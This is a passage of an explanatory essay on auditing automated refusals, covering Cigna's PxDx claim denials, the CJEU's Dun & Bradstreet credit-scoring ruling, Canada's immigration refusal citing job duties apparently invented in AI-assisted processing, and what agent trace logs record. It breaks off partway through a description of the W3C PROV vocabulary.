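Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings", and that the system automatically approves claims with correct diagnosis codes. It also said the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. In a later statement quoted by Hilton (2025) in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the company described PxDx as an industry-standard process that is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". According to another Cigna statement, reported by Hilton in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, only "a small subset" of services go through PxDx.

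PxDx may well speed up payment for claims that match the list, but that doesn't tell patients whose claims didn't match whether a doctor read their files. Faster payment also can't explain why Cigna used PxDx for the nerve test, since it was already paying all of those claims without review. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, made the same objection: "They were paying all these claims before. Then they weren't."

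Cigna is probably right that PxDx is not AI in the current sense, as it seems to be little more than a lookup in a list. Whether that counts as an "algorithm" depends on the definition. The answer makes no difference to the trace, because a doctor who signs without opening the file has not reviewed it, whether the proposed denial came from a list or a language model.

The comparison with other systems is weaker because, as ProPublica notes, Medicare and Medicaid automatically block wrongly coded claims but do not reject payment on medical grounds this way. Cigna (2025) admits in its formal answer to a lawsuit to having used PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

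Muney's defence is better than the company's. He said the system identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that making doctors review each one by hand would add costs without being efficient. A denial may be correct even if no doctor read the claim, and if a plan covers a test only for listed diagnoses, applying the list takes no medical training. But in that case the letter should give the code that failed to match and invite the patient's doctor to correct it. The words "not medically necessary" above a doctor's signature suggest that a doctor considered the patient's condition.

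### Where the lawsuit stands

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. In its motion to dismiss, Cigna (2024) used its records to show that three of the six plaintiffs had wrongly attributed their denials to PxDx. Cigna had denied Suzanne Kisting-Leung's ultrasound claims under a code for services related to something her plan did not cover. In another plaintiff's case, Cigna had asked for medical records, received none and closed the claim. The judge dismissed all three plaintiffs because they offered no evidence to the contrary.

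A patient usually can't see which process produced a refusal, although another plaintiff, Samantha Dababneh, said her letter about a vitamin D test mentioned PxDx. Randall Rentsch complained about refused spinal injections. Cigna denies sending him letters about several of them on the dates he gave, but admits that it refused some of his drug tests from August 2016 after a PxDx review.

The plaintiffs' health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement because Cigna's doctors used it. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected a reading under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports. He let some plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty (the duty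 to run a plan in its members' interests) and unfair competition. He dismissed their claims for benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

The law firm Reed Smith thinks the court effectively ruled on the merits when it rejected Cigna's reading of the plan. The firm seems right about what the plan means, but the plaintiffs still have to prove what Cigna's doctors did, because at this stage a judge asks only whether a claim is plausible.

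Dababneh and Rentsch are the remaining named plaintiffs. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and its witnesses are testifying jointly for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027.

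### Laws that require a clinician's review

Many American states already required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejected it on medical grounds. The Maryland Insurance Administration told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with its rules. Several state legislatures have considered bills on AI in coverage decisions, and some have passed them, according to NFP, an insurance broker and consultancy.

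California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician to decide medical necessity, and they must consider the patient's own clinical circumstances. It covers any "algorithm, or other software tool" as well as AI, so it would still apply to an insurer whose system is only a list. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical necessity denial individually, using independent medical judgement. An auditor could test compliance with the Arizona law the same way, by dividing a doctor's working hours by the number of signatures, and a doctor with 60,500 denials in a month would fail.

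State insurance laws generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which fall under a federal law on employee benefits. Doctors can also judge poorly when they review cases individually. Brenner cited van Terheyden's records in his letter but still upheld a refusal that an outside doctor overturned two months later.

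## Austria: a refused phone contract traced to an outside credit score

Cigna's doctors applied a list the company had written, so the records behind its denials all belonged to Cigna. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer because of another company's credit check. More than five years after she won a court order, she was still trying to find out how that company had assessed her.

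A phone operator refused a customer, identified in the court papers only as CK, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. It said that an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her not creditworthy enough. The dispute went up to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which tells national courts how to interpret EU law. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes how the case got there.

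### From the operator to the scoring company

The operator's files could presumably show that D&B had reported a poor result, but not how D&B had arrived at it, so CK had to ask D&B. She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Article 15 lets people ask a company for the data it holds on them and, if the company makes automated decisions about them, for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

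D&B gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to tell her more. D&B challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret protected the rest. In October 2019, the court ruled that D&B had broken the law by not explaining the score, or at least by not adequately explaining why it couldn't.

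The ruling became final, but D&B still gave CK no more information. She asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, to act. The city refused because it thought D&B had already done enough, so CK sued the city in the Vienna Administrative Court.

That court now had to enforce an order to provide "meaningful information" without knowing exactly what D&B had to hand over. It appointed an expert, who said CK needed at least:

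- the personal data that D&B had used, such as her date of birth, sex and address
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value D&B had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The Vienna court also saw clear signs that what D&B had told CK was untrue. The score she received showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her a 10-euro contract based on D&B's assessment.

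The CJEU considered the possibility that D&B had made a separate profile for the operator and never shown it to CK. An auditor should also consider whether the operator set a pass mark that even a good score missed, or whether its query returned a different person with a similar name. The most useful record would be a copy of D&B's reply to the operator. If it contains CK's details and the score she was shown, the auditor should check the operator's pass mark. If the score is different, the auditor has to continue the trace at D&B.

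### Why "equal weighting" explained so little

An invented example shows what the expert's list would add. A scoring company gives each person 0 to 100 points for each of three factors and averages them. A phone operator accepts anyone with an average of at least 50.

| Factor | Data on file | Interval | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 34 | 30 to 39 | 60 |
| Time at current address | 8 months | Less than 1 year | 10 |
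| District | North | Group C | 65 |

The woman's score is (60 + 10 + 65) / 3 = 45, so the operator refuses her. The company could truthfully tell her that it weighted all three factors equally, but that is true for everyone it scored, including the people who passed. The formula alone wouldn't help her much either, because it doesn't show that she got only 10 points for her time at the address.

With all four items on the expert's list, she could redo the calculation and spot a wrong input. For example, if she has really lived at her address for six years and that is worth 70 points, her score should be 65.

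She still couldn't be sure that the company had described its real method, so the expert also wanted D&B to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. If someone on that list fell in the same three intervals as the woman in the example but had a score of 60, the company would have either made a mistake or used something it did not mention.

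### When the score is itself the decision

The operator, not D&B, had refused CK the contract. The CJEU had to decide whether a scoring company can be responsible for an automated decision when another company issues the refusal, and it paused CK's case until it had ruled on a similar one from Germany.

A consumer was refused credit because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. He asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and erase the data, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. The National Law Review reports that SCHUFA considered its score merely a calculation and the lender's refusal an independent decision.

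In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected this view and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. Michalsons, a law firm, notes that the German court still had to decide whether a national exemption allowed such scoring.

Without the ruling, a lender could say that it did not know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency could say that it had not decided anything. The ruling also means that Article 22 of the GDPR applies, which allows fully automated decisions with serious effects only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human involvement, give their own view and contest the decision.

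An auditor can measure how closely a lender follows the score, although "draws strongly" sets no numerical threshold. If a lender refuses 995 of 1,000 people below the pass mark and hardly anyone above it, the score effectively determines the outcome. That remains true if an employee simply signs every refusal the score suggests, as doctors at Cigna reportedly did with proposed denials. If the lender refuses 600 of the 1,000, the score's role is harder to judge, since staff may be weighing other information.

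### What the company has to explain

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must tell her which of her personal data D&B used. Companies must provide an explanation even when the calculation is complicated.

The judges did not adopt the expert's list. They said that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A vague description also fails, because it explains too little. The Austrian federal court had already found that the remark about equal weighting did not let CK understand how D&B had arrived at her score.

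The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. In the invented example, the company could write, "You would have passed if you had lived at your address for at least a year." The woman would understand this immediately and could reply that she has lived there for six years. This seems better than sending her a formula, at least when the data is wrong.

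It is a weaker way to catch a company that misdescribes its method, because the sentence about the address could be true even if the company also used a fourth factor it did not mention. The CJEU said that the explanation must cover the procedure the company "actually" applied, and that D&B must explain any difference between the profile behind the refusal and the result it gave CK. If D&B never gave her the profile behind the refusal, she has a right to see it. But the CJEU did not give her the other people's scores, which she would need to check D&B's account herself.

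An explanation from D&B also would not necessarily include the score the operator required. If the operator refused her automatically, she could presumably ask it for the same kind of explanation, but she would then have to send two requests to find out why she was refused.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

Idaho had used a trade-secret claim to withhold its home-care formula from the people whose funds the state cut. D&B's trade-secret claim had a basis in Austrian law, which generally ruled out access to personal data if access would compromise a business or trade secret.

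Under EU law, a trade secret is information that is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and belongs to someone who has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula could well qualify. A rival that obtained D&B's could copy years of work, so D&B's wish to protect it is not unreasonable in itself.

But the CJEU held that a company cannot withhold information simply by claiming it is secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The same applies if the information includes other people's personal data. The Austrian law could not prevent this weighing, because it fixed the outcome in advance rather than case by case.

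The judges did not say how the weighing should turn out for each item on the expert's list. CK has a strong claim to her own data, which she needs to correct errors. Her points for each factor probably reveal little to a competitor, but the full formula reveals much more. A court could let her see the points and examine the formula privately. It could do the same with the list of other people's scores, or remove the names before giving her the list.

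If only the judge sees the formula, CK has to trust the judge, or an expert working for the court, to notice a mistake. In lawsuits about stolen trade secrets, an EU directive lets a court restrict a document to a small group, but the group must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. The Vienna court cited these rules when it asked the CJEU about disclosure to a judge alone. A similar arrangement would let someone on CK's side question the calculation without making it public.

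The CJEU published its judgment five years and four months after the Austrian court first ruled in CK's favour. It left the Vienna court to decide whether D&B had given her false information.

### American lenders must give reasons sooner

An applicant for credit in the United States doesn't need to start by requesting access to data. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant about a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, which covers these notices, requires a statement of the specific, principal reasons. The bureau does not accept a statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet internal standards.

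The lender can instead tell applicants that they have a right to the reasons. If they ask within 60 days, it has 30 days to answer. The rules for business loans are looser, especially for companies with annual revenue above $1 million.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation, explains how a lender can find the principal reasons behind a score. One method is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who barely passed, and report the factors where the applicant fell furthest short. Suppose a US lender used the invented score above, and people who barely passed averaged 55 points for age, 45 for time at their address and 53 for district. The refused woman scored above average on age and district but 35 points below on time at her address, so that would be the main reason.

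The lender could write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short or that its file showed eight months. A woman who had lived there for six years might guess that something was wrong, but she would have to ask what the lender had on record. The CFPB also requires lenders to disclose a factor they scored, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear.

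When a lender refuses an application because of outside information, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose that it used that information, along with any credit score it relied on and the main factors that lowered the score. The CFPB says that listing those factors does not satisfy the lender's separate duty to give its own reasons for the refusal.

The CFPB amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026. The changes cover disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes (CFPB, 2026). The duty to give reasons remains. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the rule, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026).

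The change matters to an auditor who compares groups of applicants, because Regulation B no longer contains the provisions that supported claims against lenders whose apparently neutral rules disadvantaged a protected group. An auditor can still find such a disparity, but it has less legal weight under the regulation than before.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right, which covers decisions that a deployer (an organisation using an AI system) bases on output from certain high-risk systems. People can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it seriously affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

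Credit scoring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, but Article 86 might not have helped CK much. A simple average of a few factors may not count as AI, whereas the GDPR covers automated decisions of any kind. It is also unclear which company would have to explain the refusal if D&B ran the software and the operator refused the contract after receiving only a score. The SCHUFA ruling solves this problem under the GDPR, but the courts have yet to decide whether similar reasoning applies to the AI Act.

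Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but its start date is now less clear. A law amending the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones most of the rules for high-risk systems, including duties to keep logs. For credit scoring, the law firm Cobalt (2026) confirms that the postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027.

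The amendment doesn't postpone Article 86 itself, so the right formally applies already. However, it does postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and a company could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until those rules apply. The amended Act also exempts companies whose high-risk systems were on the market before the postponed rules take effect, unless they later change the design significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. An applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone for now.

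Two cases before the CJEU already cite Article 86 of the EU AI Act. In one, a Bulgarian telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer says Article 86 covers the company's automatic calculation of fees. Smith (2026) argued in May, in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, that neither case could succeed under Article 86 yet.

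The AI amendments belong to a larger package that the European Commission published in November 2025, which also proposes changes to the GDPR. For now, an applicant can use the three laws to trace a refusal roughly this far:

| What the applicant wants to know | GDPR | US credit rules | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the company refused | On request | Within 30 days, or on request | On request |
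| Which data it used | Yes, including the values on file | The main factors, not necessarily the values | Perhaps, as "main elements" |
| How the data led to the result | The principles applied, but not necessarily the formula | No | The system's role, but perhaps not the calculation |
| What an outside scoring company did | Yes, if the decision draws strongly on its score | The score and the main factors that lowered it | Unclear |

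### What an auditor can see

An auditor working for the phone operator can look at the query sent to D&B, the reply and the operator's pass mark. None of these shows how D&B calculated the score. The auditor has no general right to inspect D&B, so the trace ends at the reply unless the contract between the two companies allows an inspection. An auditor at D&B could find the calculation correct and still miss that the operator applied the wrong pass mark.

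A data protection authority can examine both companies. Under the GDPR, it can demand access to all the personal data and other information it needs for its work, and its staff have to keep confidential information secret. D&B therefore couldn't withhold the formula from the authority as a trade secret. The authority could recalculate CK's score, compare it with the one the operator received, and test the same formula on other customers.

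The AI Act also lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, request documents that companies have to keep under the Act. After the 2026 amendment, they send the request to the authority that supervises AI systems, which must obtain the documents from the company if necessary. These bodies keep any powers they already have to approach companies directly. The provision does not give private auditors the same right.

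But recalculating a score does not reveal a wrong input. In the invented example, the authority would get 45 again, so it should show the woman the eight months on file before accepting the result.

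## Canada: a residence application refused on job duties the applicant never had

Kémy Adé, a health scientist from France with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, was a postdoctoral researcher and guest teacher at McMaster University in Canada. In late February 2026, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, refused her application for permanent residence, saying that her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she had claimed. Unlike CK, Adé could see which facts had counted against her, but her refusal letter listed duties she had never had: "wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting".

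The Toronto Star broke the story in March. Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026) repeats much of the Star's report, though the headline wrongly calls Adé Nigerian. At the bottom of the refusal letter, IRCC disclosed that generative AI had helped process the application, apparently its first such disclosure in a refusal. According to *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a summary by the reader haroldbasset on the technology site Slashdot, IRCC added that an officer had verified all generated content and that generative AI had not made or recommended the decision.

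Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, believes the software "hallucinated" her job description, meaning it produced plausible text with no basis in the file. IRCC replied that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role. In the reply as reported, IRCC did not explain where the duties came from. Vukelic asked IRCC to reconsider, and it reopened the file. Powell (2026), a Canadian lawyer, also described the file as reopened in a 7 April newspaper column, *When AI gets it wrong*. In mid-2026, Jagannathan mentioned the refusal in *Canada says a human always decides your visa* but did not mention a new decision.

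The published evidence shows only that the letter contained false job duties and that IRCC had used generative AI somewhere in the process. It is reasonable to suspect that the model invented the duties, but several accounts, including the one on Slashdot, report this as fact.

### From the letter back to her job

Adé has the letter stating IRCC's reason for refusing her application. An auditor would first compare that reason with the officer's notes in the Global Case Management System (GCMS), IRCC's database of applications. In *Haghshenas v. Canada*, the Federal Court (2023) confirmed that the reasons in these notes form part of the decision and that applicants who want the working file must ask for it. The error arose when a person or program drafted the letter if the notes describe immunology, and earlier if they describe control panels.

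IRCC said that an officer verified the generated content, but not what the officer compared it with. An officer who checked it against Adé's own employment documents should have noticed that she was not an electrician. But an officer who only checked that the text made sense, or who compared it with a stranger's misfiled letter, could honestly report having verified it. An access request or a court file could supply the notes and perhaps the officer's name. Vukelic said he would love "to see what the officer saw", which would require a stored copy of the screen. It is unknown whether IRCC has one, or a log of the documents the officer opened.

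The generated text is harder to identify. It could have been a summary of Adé's duties, a comparison with an occupation or the wording of the letter itself. The tool that generated it is also unknown. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, describes an internal chatbot for writing, summarising and analysis that the department launched in early 2026. Nothing published connects this chatbot to Adé's application.

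Zeynab Ziaie, a Toronto immigration lawyer, called generative AI a "black box" because the same prompt could produce a refusal letter one time and an acceptance the next. She is right that nobody can readily explain why a model produced particular words. In this case, an auditor can start with an easier check, using a stored copy of the model's input to see whether it included anything about control panels.

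Canada classifies jobs under the National Occupational Classification (NOC), and officers compare an applicant's duties with those of the occupation she claims. This comparison can matter even when everyone agrees on the facts. In a separate case, Wen Yin challenged a refusal of permanent residence, and the Federal Court (2025) noted that her work experience letter described many managerial duties, which belonged to a higher level than the job she had been offered. Adé's application should show the NOC code she chose, and the GCMS notes may show the one the officer used.

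Moving2Canada, an advice site for immigrants, says IRCC referred to a completely different code from hers. That would be an important clue, but the site relied on the Star's article and said it might be missing information. It also attributed a phrase to the refusal letter that the Slashdot summary quotes as the Star's own. The site may have misread the part about the code in a similar way.

The trace ends with the employment documents. Powell writes that Adé never described any of the electrical tasks in her application. Adé's copies can prove what she sent, but the auditor needs the files as received and the upload log to establish what IRCC stored under her case number. If Adé went to court, IRCC would have to produce a certified tribunal record containing all relevant documents in IRCC's possession.

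### Invention, a mixed-up file or a wrong code

At least four errors could have put control panels into Adé's letter. Each would leave different traces, assuming that IRCC kept them.

| Explanation | Employment letter in her file | What the model received | What the model produced | Occupation the officer used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model invented the duties | Hers | Her letter, or an unreadable copy | Electrical duties | The one she claimed |
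| Someone else's document got into her file | A stranger's, perhaps next to hers | The stranger's letter | An accurate summary of it | The one she claimed |
| IRCC applied the wrong code | Hers | Her letter and a description of an electrical job | The duties of that job, presented as hers | An electrical one |
| An officer pasted text from another refusal | Hers | Her letter | An accurate summary | The one she claimed |

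Comparing the model's input with its output would distinguish between most of these explanations. If the input contained only Adé's letter and the output contained robot panels, the model invented them. If the input contained an electrician's letter, the model could have produced the same output while working correctly, and the fault would lie with whoever or whatever filed the document.

The wording of the refusal offers a few weak clues. "Robot panels" sounds more like one employer's description of a job than a general classification, so a mixed-up file or pasted text is slightly more likely. A model that misread a letter about immunology would probably have listed incorrect biology duties, not wiring. It is more plausible that the model invented the duties if it received a blank or unreadable scan.

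Anyone can compare the wording with the duties the NOC lists for electrical occupations. A close match would suggest a wrong code but not prove it, since a language model may have learned the same public text.

IRCC needs to know which explanation is right because each one affects different people. If the model invented the duties, every application processed with the same tool needs checking. If the files got mixed up, an electrician's application is probably missing a letter or contains one about immunology. A wrong code might come from a typing error that affected nobody else, or from a faulty conversion table that affected hundreds.

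Reopening the file may help Adé, but a second officer can read her real employment letter and approve the application without finding out what happened the first time.

### When an officer reads a summary

IRCC received its briefing note on 12 February 2026, about two weeks before Adé's refusal. The department says in the note that it does not allow generative AI tools such as ChatGPT "in support of decision-making on client applications", and in the next paragraph lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the technologies it uses.

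The two statements are compatible only if a summary does not support a decision, and IRCC seems to classify summaries this way. Its first AI strategy, published the same month, lists summarising documents under "everyday use", a category for administrative tasks outside decision-making, according to The Indian Express' *Canada sees 90% drop in students, 70% decline in workers from 2023*.

The department kept to this position after the Adé case became public. In May, the immigration minister's press secretary said AI tools helped with "generating summaries for officers" but played no role in decisions, according to Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog*. IRCC later told Jagannathan that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application.

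This distinction holds if the officer reads the documents anyway and uses the summary to find things in them, but not if the officer relies on the summary for the fact that decides the case, as in the invented housing case. If the summary wrongly says that an applicant builds control panels, the officer will reasonably conclude that she has no experience as a health scientist.

Automated summaries could be useful because immigration files can be long, and a tired officer may overlook a sentence that a program would find. Officers also write inaccurate summaries themselves. But checking a summary properly means reading the source, which takes much of the time the summary was meant to save. An officer under pressure therefore has a reason to check only whether the summary sounds right, and language models are good at producing text that does.

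Officers do seem to be under pressure. Ziaie told Jagannathan that internal IRCC figures suggest they spend less than two minutes on each application for temporary residence, though those figures don't cover applications for permanent residence, such as Adé's. A sensible compromise would be for the officer to read the original passage whenever a refusal depends on it, which in Adé's case was one list of job duties.

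The robot panels were easy to spot, but a summary can also leave something out. If it had omitted half of Adé's real duties, the letter might have cited only insufficient experience, and she would have had much less reason to suspect a mistake.

IRCC deserves some credit for the disclaimer, because without it Adé might not have known there was generated text to ask about. The disclaimer would have been more useful if it had identified that text. Yameena Ansari, another immigration lawyer, told Jagannathan that the records applicants can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated triage (software that sorts applications before an officer sees them) affected their case.

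### Chinook and the notes IRCC did not keep

The dispute over what officers see on their screens predates generative AI. In 2018, IRCC developed Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel, to cope with a growing number of temporary residence applications. It takes information from GCMS and arranges it in columns, such as age and marital status, so that officers can read it more easily. It also offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt. IRCC insists that Chinook does not use AI and does not make or recommend decisions.

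Officers can also type working notes into Chinook. A user manual compares them to a "post-it note" marking something that needs attention. IRCC did not keep these notes or the spreadsheets that contained them, so an auditor could read the final reasons in GCMS but not the officer's working notes.

Abigail Ocran, a 28-year-old from Ghana, challenged the refusal of a permit to study business in Calgary. Government lawyers asked the Federal Court to use her case to decide whether records prepared for such challenges were deficient because the spreadsheets were missing. In *Ocran v. Canada*, the Federal Court (2022) declined to answer. Ocran had not complained about the record, and the government conceded that the question had nothing to do with the merits of her case. Justice Andrew Little upheld the refusal and left the question about Chinook for a case in which the parties disagreed about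 it. Christian (2022) notes in *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, a commentary on the ruling, that the department had wanted judicial approval for Chinook and did not get it.

*Haghshenas* did not settle the matter either. Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted to start a lift installation business in Canada, argued that AI had decided his application through Chinook. Justice Henry Brown accepted that the decision had "input assembled by artificial intelligence", although IRCC says Chinook contains no AI. He considered the AI input irrelevant because an officer had made the decision, and the court had to judge whether that decision was fair and reasonable. He did not rule on deleted notes.

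The court finally addressed them in *Mehrara v. Canada*. Fatemah Mehrara, who had run a production workshop in Iran, wanted to study management in Canada. An officer doubted that her plans made sense or that she would go home afterwards. Her lawyers argued that the court could not review the refusal properly without the Chinook material. Lawyers would usually file a motion for IRCC to produce it, but hers considered this pointless because nothing was left to produce.

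The Federal Court (2024) held that the record was complete for this case. Justice Michael Battista reasoned that working notes record passing thoughts, which the officer's final reasons replace. Apart from these notes, everything in the spreadsheet was also in GCMS. He added that judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to examine every thought an officer wrote down.

That is a fair argument against giving judges the notes in every case, but it doesn't justify deleting them. IRCC could keep them for a few years and produce them only when a court or an auditor has a specific reason to ask. If a working note in a case like Adé's read "electrician?", it would show that the error existed before anyone drafted the letter.

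Mehrara's lawyers also tried to show, by calculation, that the officer had too little time to read the application. Battista dismissed the calculation because it rested on untested assumptions that the government disputed. A similar calculation is damaging for Cigna because it uses the company's own monthly totals.

Chinook can also display risk indicators, which alert officers to patterns that IRCC associates with problems such as fraud. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) states that the GCMS notes include any indicators or keywords on an application, or "N/A" if there are none. IRCC withholds keywords connected to investigations when people request their files, because publishing them could help fraudsters. Mehrara's notes contained "N/A", and Battista concluded that indicators had played no part.

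Mehrara won anyway, because the officer's reasons did not address the detailed evidence she had submitted about her plans. Battista sent the applications to a different officer. He also warned that IRCC's "systematic daily deletion" of material from processing technology "may not reflect best practice", and that the record might be incomplete in other cases, particularly where risk indicators were present.

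Lawyers who object to Chinook in general terms have had little success. Karas and Asadi (2026) conclude from these and other rulings, in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, that an applicant has to connect the tool to a specific error. In *Khosravi v. Canada*, however, the court recognised that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

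This concern applies much more to generated summaries than to Chinook. Battista's reasoning depended on evidence that Chinook, at least in its current form, did not influence officers by "reworking or making characterizations about the evidence". Summarizing evidence reworks it. If a model described Adé's duties for the officer, its output was more than a different layout of facts already in GCMS, and IRCC would find it harder to argue that a court could do without that output.

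The court might still not need it. Under *Mehrara*, an applicant can win by showing that the reasons contradict the evidence, and Adé could do that by comparing her employment letter with the refusal. The case would be slow, since the court received more than 28,000 immigration cases in 2025, over four times as many as in 2020. A judge could then set the refusal aside without asking why it mentioned robot panels. IRCC would still have to find out for itself whether other applicants had received the same kind of refusal.

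## What agent software records: a test of six systems

To find out whether a language model invented Kémy Adé's job duties, an auditor would have to compare the model's input with its output. Developers often build agents on ready-made software from companies such as Amazon, OpenAI and Google. This software can write a log of each run, called a trace, and an auditor following the rejection back past the agent step depends largely on what the trace contains.

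Traces exist mainly for engineers. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a 2026 introduction to the subject, starts with a developer who doesn't know why an agent took 45 seconds to answer a simple question. An auditor wants to know which facts and rules led to a rejection, and a trace detailed enough to find a slow step may not contain them.

### Inside a trace

A trace is a set of linked records, called spans, that each cover one operation. The main operations are calls to the language model, calls to tools and their results, and hand-offs, in which one agent passes the work to another.

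Suppose the city that refused the housing allowance now uses two agents. One reads the applicant's documents and writes the summary, and the other compares the summary with the income limit and proposes a decision. A complete trace could look like this:

| Time | Operation | Content | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:40:02 | Model call | The application goes in; the model asks for the payslip | Conversation 71, response r1, tool call t1 |
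| 9:40:03 | Tool call | The tool returns the text of the payslip | Conversation 71, tool call t1 |
| 9:40:06 | Model call | The payslip goes in; "monthly income 2,250" comes out | Conversation 71, response r2 |
| 9:40:07 | Hand-off | The second agent receives the summary | Conversation 71 |
| 9:40:09 | Model call | The summary and the limit go in; a proposed refusal comes out | Conversation 71, response r3 |

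Each request shares an identifier with its result, so an auditor can match the two. For example, t1 appears in both the request for the payslip and the result. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common names for such records, also provides fields for the agent's name and version.

None of these numbers is the applicant's case number. Unless the city stores the case number with the conversation number, an auditor starting from the refusal letter has to use the time of day to work out which of that morning's conversations was the applicant's.

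### Prompts and outputs are off by default

A trace often lacks the information in the content column of that table. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out what software should record about a model call. The usual items include the model requested, the model that produced the response, a response number and the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments that models process). Software "SHOULD NOT" capture instructions, inputs and outputs by default, but should let developers switch this on. Recording what a tool received and returned, or which documents a search retrieved, is also optional.

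With the default settings, the city's trace would show that a model received perhaps 900 tokens at 9:40 and returned 60. It wouldn't include the figure 2,250 or any text from the payslip, so the auditor would know that the model had written something but couldn't check it.

There are good reasons for the default. OpenTelemetry notes that this content is often sensitive and large, storing it can be expensive, and regulations may restrict it. An engineer looking for a slow database query has no reason to read an applicant's payslip. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the trace. This seems right for decisions on applications, because the organisation can limit who reads the payslip and an auditor can still find it. However, the reference is useful only while the organisation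 keeps the content.

Even with content capture on, a record may be incomplete. The conventions allow software to shorten messages, and a shortened payslip could lack the line about the holiday payment. Engineers also commonly keep only a sample of traces. Under the conventions, software should upload content whether or not the trace is in the sample, so the city could have the payslip text and the summary but not the trace that connects them.

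The conventions now have their own repository. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a short notice on the old page, directs readers there. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, reported in August 2026 that content capture was still optional and that the new repository had no official release yet.

TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a commentary on the conventions, points out that they also lack a field for a human approval and a way to tie an approval to the action it authorised. The city's case management system may well hold the officer's sign-off, but a developer has to connect it to the trace.

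### Following a graph backwards

Once the records exist, an auditor needs a way to trace a result to its sources. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a vocabulary for this called PROV. It describes provenance, the record of what a piece of information was made from, by which activity and by whom.

PROV has three basic kinds of thing. An entity is something like a payslip or a summary. An activity happens over a period of time, such as a model call. An agent bears responsibility for an activity, so in PROV the word covers people and organisations as well as software. Among the relations between them are:

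- *used*, from an activity to an entity it took in
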